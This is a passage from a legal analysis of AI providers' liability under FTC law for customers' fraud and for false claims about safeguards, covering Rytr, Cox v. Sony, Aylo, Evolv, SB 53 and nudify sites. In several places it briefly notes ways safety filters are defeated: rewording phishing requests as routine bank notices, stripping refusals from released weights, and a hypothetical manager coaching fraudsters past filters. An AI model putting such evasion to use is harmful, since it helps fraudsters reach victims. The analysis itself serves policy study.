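Suppose the FTC had searched review sites for sentences from the 83,000 moving reviews and found 5,000 of them, posted under invented names. The dissenters could no longer object that the FTC had not found a single published review, and families choosing a mover would have read the fakes. This evidence would help the unfairness count most, because that count has no separate knowledge requirement. The FTC would still have to weigh the harm against the benefits, and would have a much better chance if it attacked the lack of a limit rather than the whole feature. The deception count might still fail, because proof that a subscriber posted fakes would not establish that Rytr had reason to know about it.

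If Rytr had advertised the feature with the slogan "Fifty five-star reviews by Friday, no customers needed", it could hardly have claimed to be selling a drafting aid for honest shoppers. *Grokster* would then have counted against it, as would the spyware case in which a judge concluded from CyberSpy's own advertisements that the product was meant for abuse. Rytr could have argued that a slogan does not show what any particular subscriber will do, but that argument would have been hard to make about people who had responded to the slogan. Its real marketing was much less incriminating. Truth in Advertising observed that Rytr seemed to be appealing to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs, not consumers, but one would expect that because many of its other tools were for writing advertisements.

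If Rytr had sold finished fake reviews, the FTC might not have needed either theory. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* prohibits selling fake reviews, and a knowing violation can bring civil penalties. It is harder to say that a company "sells" reviews when it charges a monthly fee for software that can also write emails and song lyrics.

A warning to Rytr would change the deception count the most. If a review site had sent Rytr 2,000 fake reviews of moving companies, and Rytr had traced them to one account but kept collecting $29 a month from it, the facts would be very close to those of the *Waltham* clock case. Liability would then be consistent with both the 2025 order and Ferguson's dissent, but it would not justify the 2024 remedy. An order could require Rytr to close such accounts and act on credible reports while everyone else kept the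 feature.

The hardest case is one without an outside warning. Suppose a manager at Rytr received a monthly list of the heaviest users and saw 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches next to one subscriber's name. The FTC could argue that any reasonable business would have understood what the subscriber was doing, or at least asked. Rytr could reply that the figure measured only how much text the subscriber had generated, not how it was used. The 2025 order does not resolve this. The commissioners faulted the complaint for failing to allege that Rytr had reason to know, but did not decide whether figures like these could ever be enough to establish that.

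## What a general-purpose provider knows about misuse

The Rytr reversal did not settle how much evidence gives a company "reason to know" that a customer is breaking the law. The question is harder for the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning any developer or deployer that offers one to the public. A provider with 100 million users can be certain that some of them are committing fraud, but it usually doesn't know which ones.

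### Four degrees of knowledge

Suppose that fraudsters use a chatbot to write fake bank messages. Depending on the evidence, the provider might be in any of these positions:

- It knows that some users will misuse the chatbot, as the seller of almost any useful tool does.
- It knows that this type of misuse is common, because banks keep complaining about it.
- It has reason to know that a given customer is doing it, because its records show that one account wrote 4,000 messages in the names of six different banks.
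- It actually knows, because an employee has read the messages and concluded that they are fraudulent.

In its 2025 Rytr order, the FTC described the means-and-instrumentalities theory as making the supplier of a product with lawful uses liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a particular customer is misusing the product. News reports about scams are therefore not enough to make the supplier liable.

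Unfairness has no separate knowledge requirement, but a provider that knows a type of fraud is common can hardly argue that the next victim's loss was unpredictable.

### The proposed rule for suppliers

In February 2024 the FTC proposed to add supplier liability to its impersonation rule, which prohibits falsely posing as a government agency or a business. The proposal would have extended the rule to the impersonation of individuals and prohibited supplying goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that they "will be used" for unlawful impersonation.

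The FTC's press release gave "an AI platform that creates images, video, or text" as an example of a business that its proposed impersonation rule could cover. Khan and the other two commissioners then in office also meant the rule to cover the developer of an "AI software tool" and other "upstream actors", according to *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation-Fraud Rulemaking* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Who's Liable for Deepfakes?* (2024) explains that a developer could face a case if it had reason to know that a third party would use its system or the output to pose as someone in a fraud. The rule would have prohibited conduct such as creating fake dating profiles and calling people while posing as their grandchild, with or without a cloned voice. Between 2019 and 2023, consumers reported losing about $339 million to people posing as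 family or friends and almost $5 billion to romance scams, according to the FTC.

The FTC added the knowledge requirement as a concession to trade groups, which had objected that an earlier version, from 2022, could make innocent suppliers strictly liable because it did not mention knowledge. USTelecom, which represents broadband companies, suggested "knowledge or reason to expect". The Consumer Technology Association wanted knowledge or conscious avoidance. The cable industry's association wanted to require both actual knowledge and that the supplier had itself provided something deceptive. The FTC chose one of the broader options. The provision would have made suppliers liable to civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 alone does not.

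Szóka and Jung (2024), writing for a technology policy think tank in *Comments of TechFreedom*, objected that essentially every AI developer has reason to know that criminals can use generative AI for impersonation, because such scams are common and well publicized. They argued that developers would therefore need "Know Your Customer" checks like those banks use, which only the largest companies could afford. They wanted the FTC to state that suppliers need not investigate their customers in advance.

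The FTC had already taken the opposite view in its March 2024 notice, writing that the proposal "would not create or impose any compliance costs" because supplying the means for such fraud was already illegal. This is hard to believe, because a company that may owe penalties for misuse it had reason to know about will spend money checking for it, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

Three trade groups wanted a hearing on whether the provision would oblige companies to act against misuse and what that would cost. In December 2024 the FTC shelved the provision without rejecting it on its merits. It decided not to proceed "at this time" and concluded that it therefore did not need to address the groups' questions.

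TechFreedom had found a real flaw, but the main problem was that the proposed text did not specify whose use counted, not that it said "reason to know". If any user's fraud was enough, even an actual-knowledge standard would have covered every large provider, since each knows that someone will misuse its model. If only fraud by the customer receiving the service counted, widely reported scams would not be enough, and most of the objection would disappear. The FTC could have specified whose fraud counted in a few more words, as it later did in the Rytr order.

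The FTC would still have had to explain whether a supplier must seek out information. The Restatement of Torts distinguishes "reason to know", which depends on information a person already has, from "should know", which can include facts that a reasonable investigation would have uncovered. The FTC blurred this distinction by citing as precedents its rules on home insulation and franchises, which use "know or should know". ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* noted that it was difficult to predict what the agency would accept as reason to know.

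Under the narrower meaning, a provider would not have to check every user's identity. Identity checks would also reveal little about what a customer is planning, since a fraudster can have a genuine passport. They are mainly useful for making it harder for a banned user to return under another name.

### Knowing or consciously avoiding knowing

TechFreedom wanted the FTC to borrow the standard from its Telemarketing Sales Rule. That rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) prohibits giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer if one "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the seller or telemarketer is breaking specified parts of it. The knowledge must concern a particular wrongdoer. The rule could already apply to a company that supplies a talking AI model to a telemarketer it knows to be dishonest, but it would not help the retired teacher, who received an email.

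Conscious avoidance is a demanding standard if courts define it as the Supreme Court defined "willful blindness" in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. Under that definition, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Carelessness or knowingly running a risk is not enough. A manager who forbids an analyst to review an account that both think is a scam would probably meet this test, but a company that never hired an analyst would not.

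### Cases that require intent

The Supreme Court has required even more in cases about copyright and terrorism. In *Grokster*, the 2005 file-sharing case, it relied on three kinds of evidence that the companies wanted users to infringe. According to Ochoa, the companies pursued former users of Napster, a service known for music piracy, made no attempt to develop filters, and earned more advertising revenue as use of their software grew. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

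The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after an ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that expressly covers aiding and abetting. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and the family identified no duty to cut off customers who used the services for illegal ends. Under the Court's approach, stronger evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of help, and vice versa.

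The most recent decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), is even more favorable to providers. Over about two years, a firm working for record companies sent Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, 163,148 notices identifying connections used for piracy. Cox warned and suspended subscribers but terminated only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

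All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service was "tailored" to it, meaning the service had no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to prevent it.

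Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not the rule. She pointed out that an internet provider could now sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who said a competitor had cut him off because of years of piracy. She would have let courts infer intent in some cases where a company was substantially certain of the consequences and went ahead anyway.

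For a general-purpose product that its provider does not promote for misuse, the standards compare as follows:

| What the provider knows | Means and instrumentalities, as the FTC described it in 2025 | Telemarketing Sales Rule | Copyright law after *Cox* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some users will misuse the product | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| A type of misuse is common | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
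| It has reason to know about a given customer | Enough | Not enough without conscious avoidance | Not enough |
| It actually knows about a given customer | Enough | Enough if it gives substantial help | Not enough |

*Cox* may affect AI companies even though it does not interpret the FTC Act. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* mentions generative AI services among those the decision could affect. The most worrying part for the FTC is probably that Thomas relied on *Central Bank*, the securities case that critics already cite against means and instrumentalities liability. A court that applied the same reasoning to Section 5 might excuse even a provider that knowingly kept a fraud ring as a customer.

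The FTC could reply that an AI provider does much more than Cox did. Cox could not control what its subscribers did online or distinguish between people who shared a connection, whereas an AI provider receives each request and composes the answer. Ochoa criticizes the majority for ignoring a related difference between a manufacturer that sells a video recorder and never sees the buyer again and a service that can end its relationship with a known wrongdoer. These are good distinctions, but the majority's rule does not depend on them. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case if it alleged unfairness, which does not require intent.

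### What counts as evidence

An outside complaint is most useful when it helps the provider identify the account responsible. If a bank sends the full text of a fraudulent message and the time it arrived, the provider can search its logs for that text. The provider learns only that a type of misuse is common if the bank just writes that scammers like the chatbot.

Logs can be better evidence than the complaint. A user who asks for a message that will make an elderly woman reveal her passcode has nearly admitted to fraud. A large number of fake bank messages is weaker evidence, since a company that trains bank employees to recognize scams would generate them too.

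Providers with millions of users also rely on automated filters to flag suspicious accounts, and a single flag may be very weak evidence of misuse. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to fraudsters, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. It flags 90 fraudsters and about 1,000 honest customers. A flagged account therefore has only about an 8% chance of being fraudulent, which would justify a closer look but not concluding that the customer is a criminal.

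A second signal can change this. Suppose that half of the flagged fraudsters, but only 0.5% of the wrongly flagged customers, have also sent messages in the names of several unrelated banks. About 45 fraudsters and 5 honest customers then show both signals, so a customer who shows both has a 90% chance of being a fraudster. The provider then probably has reason to know of the fraud, even if no employee has looked at the results.

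Red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful, show what the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, but they provide no information about any customer. The results matter more to an unfairness claim, especially if the testers recommended an inexpensive fix and the company rejected it. System cards, which developers publish to describe a model's tests and risks, can show when a developer knew about a weakness, but a card that only lists fraud among thirty possible harms adds little to what everyone knows.

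Some AI laboratories also publish threat reports about users they have caught and banned. Such a report is evidence that a type of misuse is common and that the company can detect it, so the company would have trouble arguing later that monitoring is impractical. But it is also evidence that the company acted on what it found. The FTC may also be able to see the unpublished material behind these reports, since its October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security incidents and safeguards.

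### The monitoring paradox

An actual-knowledge standard seems to reward less careful companies. A provider that studies its logs may discover a fraud ring and so acquire the knowledge that could make it liable, while a competitor that deletes its logs every night can truthfully say it knew nothing. A reason-to-know standard helps only a little, because it still depends on information the company has.

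The paradox is less serious for a provider that acts on its findings. Knowing about a fraud ring is not a violation, and a provider that promptly closes the ring's account stops supplying it. The legal danger comes from findings that nobody acts on, such as hundreds of flagged accounts waiting for review. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a provider not to monitor more than its staff can handle.

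Conscious avoidance covers companies that stop looking because they suspect what they would find. For example, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, prosecutors in the criminal case against Backpage, a website known for prostitution ads, accused its managers of artificially limiting how many reports went to the national center for missing and exploited children. But the concept does not cover a provider that has never kept logs because its customers want privacy, since such a provider has no particular suspicion to avoid confirming.

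Unfairness law can reach a general-purpose provider that doesn't know about misuse, because failing to monitor can itself be the unfair practice. The FTC took this approach with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system wrongly identified shoppers as shoplifters. *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025), a post by FTC staff, recounts the agency's allegation that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches. Such a company cannot defend itself by saying it didn't know its error rate. The post, published in the last weeks of Lina Khan's chairmanship, also advised companies that offer AI models to assess and reduce harm both before and during deployment.

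A staff blog post has no legal force, and an unfairness claim would solve only part of the problem. The FTC would have to prove that monitoring prevents more harm than it causes, and reading millions of private conversations to find a few fraudsters is a substantial harm. The FTC would have a better case for demanding something less intrusive, such as counting the messages generated by each account in a bank's name.

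Congress addressed this problem in copyright law with a 1998 statute. Websites that host users' files do not have to search for infringement, but to be sure of protection from liability, they must remove infringing material when a copyright owner notifies them. Section 5 of the FTC Act has no equivalent rule, so a provider that responds to every complaint has a good argument that it acted reasonably but could still be held liable.

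### One model, four providers

In this invented example, four companies offer the same text model, and fraudsters use all four versions to write fake bank messages.

Alder runs the model on its own servers, lists fraud as a risk in its system card, and has received no complaints. It knows only what everyone knows, so it would not be liable under any of the three standards in the table. The FTC could bring an unfairness case only if it had evidence of likely harm and could name a worthwhile safeguard that Alder lacked. The system card's list of risks would add almost nothing to that case, and Alder should not be worse off for having published it.

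Birch has received 600 complaints from three banks, with copies of the messages attached. Many of the messages contain the same odd phrase. An employee could search the logs for it in an hour and would find twelve accounts, but Birch only sends the banks a form letter. Birch clearly knows that this type of fraud is common. It is debatable whether it has reason to know about the twelve accounts, because it has all the necessary information but has never put it together. Birch would object that the FTC was imposing a duty to investigate. The FTC has the better argument, since the complaints led directly to the records, but it might not need to win this point. Birch ignored repeated warnings, as Qchex did, and a one-hour search is an easy precaution. If a manager had forbidden the search for fear of losing a large customer, Birch would also have consciously avoided knowing.

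An analyst at Cedar has read the messages from one account, confirmed the fraud and recommended closing the account. A sales manager keeps it open because the customer pays $6,000 a month. Cedar has actual knowledge, which is enough under the FTC's 2025 order. Its best defense would be *Cox*, since the company wanted the customer's money and did not care whether the fraud succeeded.

Prosecutors would have a harder time than the FTC. Just Security contrasts Backpage, whose employees rewrote illegal ads, with FedEx, which allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings but treated them like any other customer. The Justice Department dropped its case against FedEx four days into the trial. Cedar would look more like Backpage if its sales manager had told the fraudsters how to word requests to get past its filters.

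Dogwood has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it without Dogwood's involvement. Dogwood has no accounts to close or logs to search. If the banks complain, it will learn that fraudsters use its model, but not who they are. Its position is close to that of the video recorder's manufacturer, and a claim based on knowledge of a particular customer would almost certainly fail. There might be an exception if Dogwood had itself helped a fraud ring adapt the model.

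Releasing weights is therefore a very effective way to remain ignorant of misuse, but it is conscious avoidance under the *Global-Tech* test only if Dogwood already suspected some specific fact. Dogwood cannot recall the copies, so an unfairness case would have to focus on the release itself and on what Dogwood knew that day. The main evidence would then be red-team results, such as a finding that anyone could remove the model's refusals for a few dollars. Even so, *Neovi* would be a weaker precedent against Dogwood than against the others, because Dogwood's computers do not generate the messages.

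Complaints about one version of Dogwood's model also make similar misuse of the next version easier to predict, and Dogwood can still decide whether to release that version. Any company that downloads the weights and sells access to the model has its own customer accounts and can keep logs, so it could end up in Birch's or Cedar's position even if Dogwood never does.

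## False promises of safety as a second route to liability

A provider that knows nothing about a particular fraudster can still violate Section 5 by making false claims about its safeguards. Suppose the email-writing service in the retired teacher's case had advertised that its filters stop scammers from impersonating banks. If the filters rarely worked, the company would have deceived its own subscribers.

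### What makes a claim deceptive

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to a congressman, over the dissents of two commissioners. Under the test, a company's words, silence or conduct are deceptive if they are likely to mislead consumers, the consumers' reaction is reasonable, and the point is material. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

A representation can be express or implied, and the FTC judges the advertisement as a whole. Accurate fine print may not make up for a false headline. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react. If a developer tells parents its chatbot is safe for children, a warning in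 its terms of service that filters can fail would therefore do little to protect it from liability.

A company can also deceive people by making a claim it has no basis for. Most advertisements with factual claims imply that the advertiser has some grounds for them, so a developer that has never tested its filters misleads buyers by saying they work.

A claim is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. It also regards materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept", because people who would have chosen differently have already been harmed. The FTC therefore doesn't need to prove a further loss, such as money stolen by a fraudster.

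### Claims that evidence can disprove

The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. It also leaves honest opinions alone if consumers understand who holds them and on what basis. But context can turn a boast into a factual claim. When one company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC refused to treat the phrase as puffery because it made the exaggerated claims around it more believable.

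These invented statements about AI range from boasts to claims that records or tests could disprove:

| Statement | How the FTC would probably see it | What would show that it was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "The world's most trustworthy AI" | Puffery, unless specific claims surround it | Probably nothing |
| "We believe our chatbot is safe for teenagers" | Opinion | Messages in which the company's own safety staff said the opposite |
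| "Our filters block 99% of attempts to write phishing emails" | Fact | Tests with realistic requests |
| "We close every account that we catch committing fraud" | Fact | One account left open after staff confirmed the fraud |

Even an accurate number can mislead. Suppose the advertised 99% came from a test of 1,000 blunt requests such as "write a phishing email", and the filters stopped only 600 of 1,000 requests in a second test that described the same messages as routine bank notices. A buyer would reasonably take the 99% to cover the requests real fraudsters make, but fraudsters are unlikely to announce what they are doing.

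### How a user's crime becomes evidence

In a deception case, the company's violation is its own statement, and the user's crime helps show that the statement was false. How much the crime proves depends on what the company claimed. A single phishing email made with the service disproves a claim that nobody can use it for phishing, but is almost no evidence against a claim to block 99% of attempts. If the company promised only to test its filters before each release, users' fraud would not show that it had broken the promise, and the FTC would need the company's records.

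The closest precedent is a settlement with Aylo, which runs Pornhub and other pornography sites. Users had uploaded child sexual abuse material and sexual videos of people who had not consented. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) lists the promises Aylo allegedly broke. Aylo said it promptly reviewed videos flagged by users, but it looked at a video only after more than fifteen separate flags. Over eight years, more than 700,000 flagged videos piled up on Pornhub without review. Aylo eventually checked 70,000 of them and found that 30% contained child sexual abuse. It promised to ban people who uploaded such material, but they could return with a new username and email address. It also claimed that its "fingerprinting" technology stopped anyone from re-uploading removed videos, but for four years the technology did not work effectively.

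AI providers make promises very similar to Aylo's when they say they review abuse reports, ban offenders and detect repeat attempts. Both commissioners who later set aside the Rytr order, Ferguson and Meador, supported the case against Aylo. According to the FTC, the settlement requires Aylo to run a program to keep illegal content off its sites and to verify that everyone shown is a consenting adult. It also imposes a $15 million penalty, suspended once Aylo pays $5 million to Utah, which sued alongside the FTC. These terms require much more than truthful claims, probably because the complaint also charged that distributing the videos was unfair in itself.

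In 2024 the FTC brought a similar claim against NGL Labs, whose app let teenagers receive anonymous messages. NGL advertised "world class AI content moderation" that would filter out bullying, but users complained of rampant bullying and threats. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering the app to minors, in a settlement that also resolved several other charges. All five commissioners voted for the case, including the two who would dissent in Rytr a few months later.

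States can use the same theory and seek larger penalties. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices, and the penalties totaled $375 million (Fortune, 2026). The state had contrasted Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety with its secret internal research, according to MLex. Part of the harm came from predators who used Meta's platforms. *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (JURIST, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal. Arizona has since sued OpenAI over its claims about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

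For the deception count in such a case, the enforcer has to show what the company claimed, how consumers understood it, and what the company's safeguards actually did. It does not have to show that the company caused the crime or knew about a particular criminal, or that a safeguard could have prevented more harm than it would cost. The FTC could find much of the evidence it needs in the marketing and safeguard records it demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

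### Strangers who never saw the claim

The company's advertising for its email-writing service deceived subscribers, whose injury is that they paid for something other than what they were promised. The teacher never read the advertising, so the company didn't deceive her, and an order based on the subscribers' injury may do nothing for her.

The company could also argue that its claim wasn't material even to the subscribers, since someone who buys the service to write newsletters may not care whether it refuses to help scammers. The FTC presumes that express safety claims are material, but the company's argument still has some force when the danger is to other people. The argument is much weaker if the company made the claim to deployers. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, has good reason to care whether strangers can misuse it.

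The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies shows how little a deception order can do for an injured third party. Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to schools and allegedly claimed they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. When school officials made the system more sensitive, half of its alarms were false. The digital rights group EFF quotes the complaint's allegation that calling the product a "weapons detection" system rather than a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction".

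Evolv settled in November 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the company needs competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about detecting weapons. The order let some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them, but it gave the student nothing. Even the right to cancel was controversial, because Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not refunds. Ferguson supported this right in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) but thought it was on "the very edge" of the agency's authority.

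Evolv could comply with the ban on misleading claims by changing its advertising without changing the scanner. That might still protect students indirectly, since a school that knows a scanner misses knives can hire guards or buy something else. The indirect benefit is smaller for a text model, because if the email-writing service stopped advertising its filters, honest subscribers might leave but the fraudsters would have no reason to.

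A separate FTC charge against Evolv concerned a report on its scanners, which the company had described as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment and to remove negative findings from the report. A developer would face the same problem if it called an outside evaluation of its model independent after choosing the tests and editing the results.

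### Other AI cases and the present FTC's preference

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The final order, which all five commissioners approved in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and have evidence before claiming again that the service performs like a real lawyer. A developer would make the same mistake if it advertised its automatic filters as equal to human moderators without comparing them.

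Most of the more recent cases concern exaggerated performance or earnings. DiResta and the FTC's announcements describe these:

| Company | Alleged deception | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online shops run with AI software, costing buyers more than $15 million | Ban on selling business opportunities; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Air AI | False claims about earnings, refunds and the performance of its services | Ban on selling business opportunities; $18 million judgment, of which the operators must pay $50,000 |
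| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms | An AI service that supposedly chose advertisements by listening to people's conversations, but really consisted of resold email lists | $930,000 in total |

The FTC (2026) made the Cox Media Group orders final in August. None of these three cases involved a safeguard against misuse, so Aylo is still the best evidence that the current FTC would bring a case that did.

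DiResta calls the FTC's policy a "dual approach" in which the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. When it set aside the Rytr order, the FTC promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about their generative AI. DLA Piper (2026) quotes an agency statement that presents such cases as a way to reinforce trust in the marketplace. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that treats undisclosed distortion of AI outputs as deception.

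The FTC's preference for cases about false claims makes sense given the White House's instruction not to burden innovation. An order against a false claim leaves the product on sale, and the company can keep making the claim if it finds evidence to support it. These cases also let the FTC avoid the disputed question of whether Section 5 covers helping someone else commit fraud. Ferguson could therefore support the cases against NGL, Evolv and DoNotPay while rejecting the one against Rytr, without contradicting himself.

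### Whether safety documents are promises to consumers

Developers publish many statements about misuse outside their advertising. Usage policies list what users may not do, system cards report a model's tests and risks, and safety frameworks describe what the developer will do before it releases a more dangerous model. None of the settlements above depended on a system card or a safety framework.

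A usage policy that only forbids fraud is an instruction to users. If it also says that the company monitors accounts and bans offenders, it is a promise about the company's own conduct as well. The FTC blurred this distinction in its case against Aylo by contrasting the abusive videos on Aylo's sites with the company's claim that they were "strictly prohibited". But Aylo had also claimed to enforce the prohibition, so the case doesn't establish that a company can be liable for deception just because users break a rule in its policy.

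System cards are harder to classify because few chatbot subscribers read them. Their audience includes engineers at companies deciding which model to build on. The FTC judges a claim addressed to experts, such as a drug advertisement for doctors, by what those experts know, so a technical table could mislead a deployer's engineers even if the public never saw it. Ferguson also counted Aylo's statements to the press and to members of Congress as part of its deception. A developer probably can't avoid liability for a false claim just because the claim appears in a technical report, especially if the developer repeats it when announcing the model.

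An accurate system card can also be evidence that a developer's advertising is misleading. If the card reports that testers defeated the filters in 40% of attempts while the home page promises "robust protection against misuse", the company would struggle to argue that it didn't know about the weakness. Arguing that consumers could have found the figure deep in a long system card would be a poor defense.

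Safety frameworks mostly describe what developers will do in the future. A developer might promise, for example, not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until its safeguards pass a specified test. Breaking that promise might be deceptive, since the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception mentions failure to perform promised services, but the test isn't really a service that subscribers pay for. Deception would be easier to show if the developer released the model and falsely announced that the safeguards had passed.

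### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

A California law avoids some of these difficulties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, on September 29, 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year, as ZwillGen summarizes. In their transparency reports, they must include the results of those assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers can publish this information in a system card.

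SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk, and forbids large ones to make such statements about their frameworks. To enforce this ban, the state doesn't have to argue that a system card is advertising. According to DLA Piper (2025), the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

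But the ban covers very little ordinary misuse. The statute, as reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A false statement about filters against bank fraud would normally fall outside this definition. A false statement about the risk of a person using a model to attack a water utility would probably fall outside it too, however many people the attack killed, because a human would be directing it.

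### The incentive to say less

If liability depends on false statements, a company can reduce its risk by saying less about safety. A developer that publishes a 12% failure rate for its filters gives the FTC a claim to check, and the figure may become misleading if an update weakens the filters and nobody corrects the page. A competitor that publishes nothing avoids this risk. Vague claims are also safer under the puffery rule, since "we take safety seriously" is much harder to disprove than a percentage. Even under SB 53, a lawyer might advise executives to say nothing about catastrophic risk beyond what the law requires.

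However, companies that say nothing about safety lose sales. Evolv could hardly have sold scanners to schools without saying that they detected weapons, and a bank choosing a chatbot will ask how easily people can misuse it.

Once a company makes a claim, it can't leave out facts needed to keep that claim from misleading consumers. If a developer advertises that outside experts tested its safeguards but doesn't mention that the experts broke through in an afternoon, the advertisement is deceptive even though every word is true. Selling a product also implies that it is fit for its purpose, but an email-writing service that writes good emails meets that standard even if scammers also use it. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, an omission isn't deceptive merely because the missing information would have helped consumers. A deception claim would therefore probably fail if the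 company has said nothing about misuse.

The FTC could still call the silence unfair, as it did when International Harvester failed to warn drivers about fuel fires, but it would then have to prove causation and weigh the harm against the benefits. A warning is also less useful here, because telling subscribers that scammers use the service would not have protected the teacher, whereas the drivers could have avoided the fires if they had known about the danger.

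Mandatory disclosure deals more directly with developers that say nothing about safety. The FTC's rule on home insulation requires sellers to test their products by a standard method and advertise the result, because buyers otherwise had no way to compare products. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk but largely lets them choose their methods, so two companies' reports may not be comparable. A rule closer to the insulation rule might require every provider to publish how often its model complied with a standard set of requests for help with fraud. An independent body would have to keep the requests secret and change them often, or developers would train their models to refuse those requests and little else.

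## Sexual image generators, from single-purpose apps to Grok

A "nudify" service turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image of them. Some websites do nothing else. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers questions and writes text, but around January 2026 people used it to sexualize photographs of women and children on an enormous scale. The lawsuits over Grok therefore test how far liability for a tool with one harmful purpose extends to a product with many lawful ones.

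### San Francisco's suit against nudify sites

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. City officials called the suit the first of its kind (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, 2024). The complaint alleges that the sites' "primary purpose" is to create fake nudes of women and girls without their consent. It quotes one site that asked why anyone would waste time taking a woman on dates when the site could supply nudes of her (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *San Francisco sues popular AI sites to "undress," "nudify" women & girls*, 2024).

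Chiu relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A practice can count as unlawful under this law if it violates another statute, and the city alleged that the sites broke state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. The city also called the practice unfair because the harm to consumers "greatly outweighs any benefits", as quoted in Engadget's *San Francisco aims to take down AI undressing websites in new lawsuit*. A site that only undresses people has very few benefits to weigh against that harm. The sites advertised to people who wanted to see someone else undressed, though an owner could say that some users upload photographs of themselves.

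The sites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to the complaint, or about 1.1 million a day. Visit counts don't show how many people the sites were used to make fake nudes of. The city hardly needed that number because the sellers' own advertisements showed what the product was for, as in the FTC's spyware cases.

In March 2025 the city attorney amended the complaint to name owners whose identities the city had not known. Ten websites have since gone offline, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*. The city also wants $2,500 for each violation and an order that stops the owners from opening similar sites. But closing a site doesn't change the model it used. Chien told the public broadcaster KQED that some of the biggest technology platforms release the open-source tools these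 businesses are built on.

### From "Spicy" videos to edited photographs

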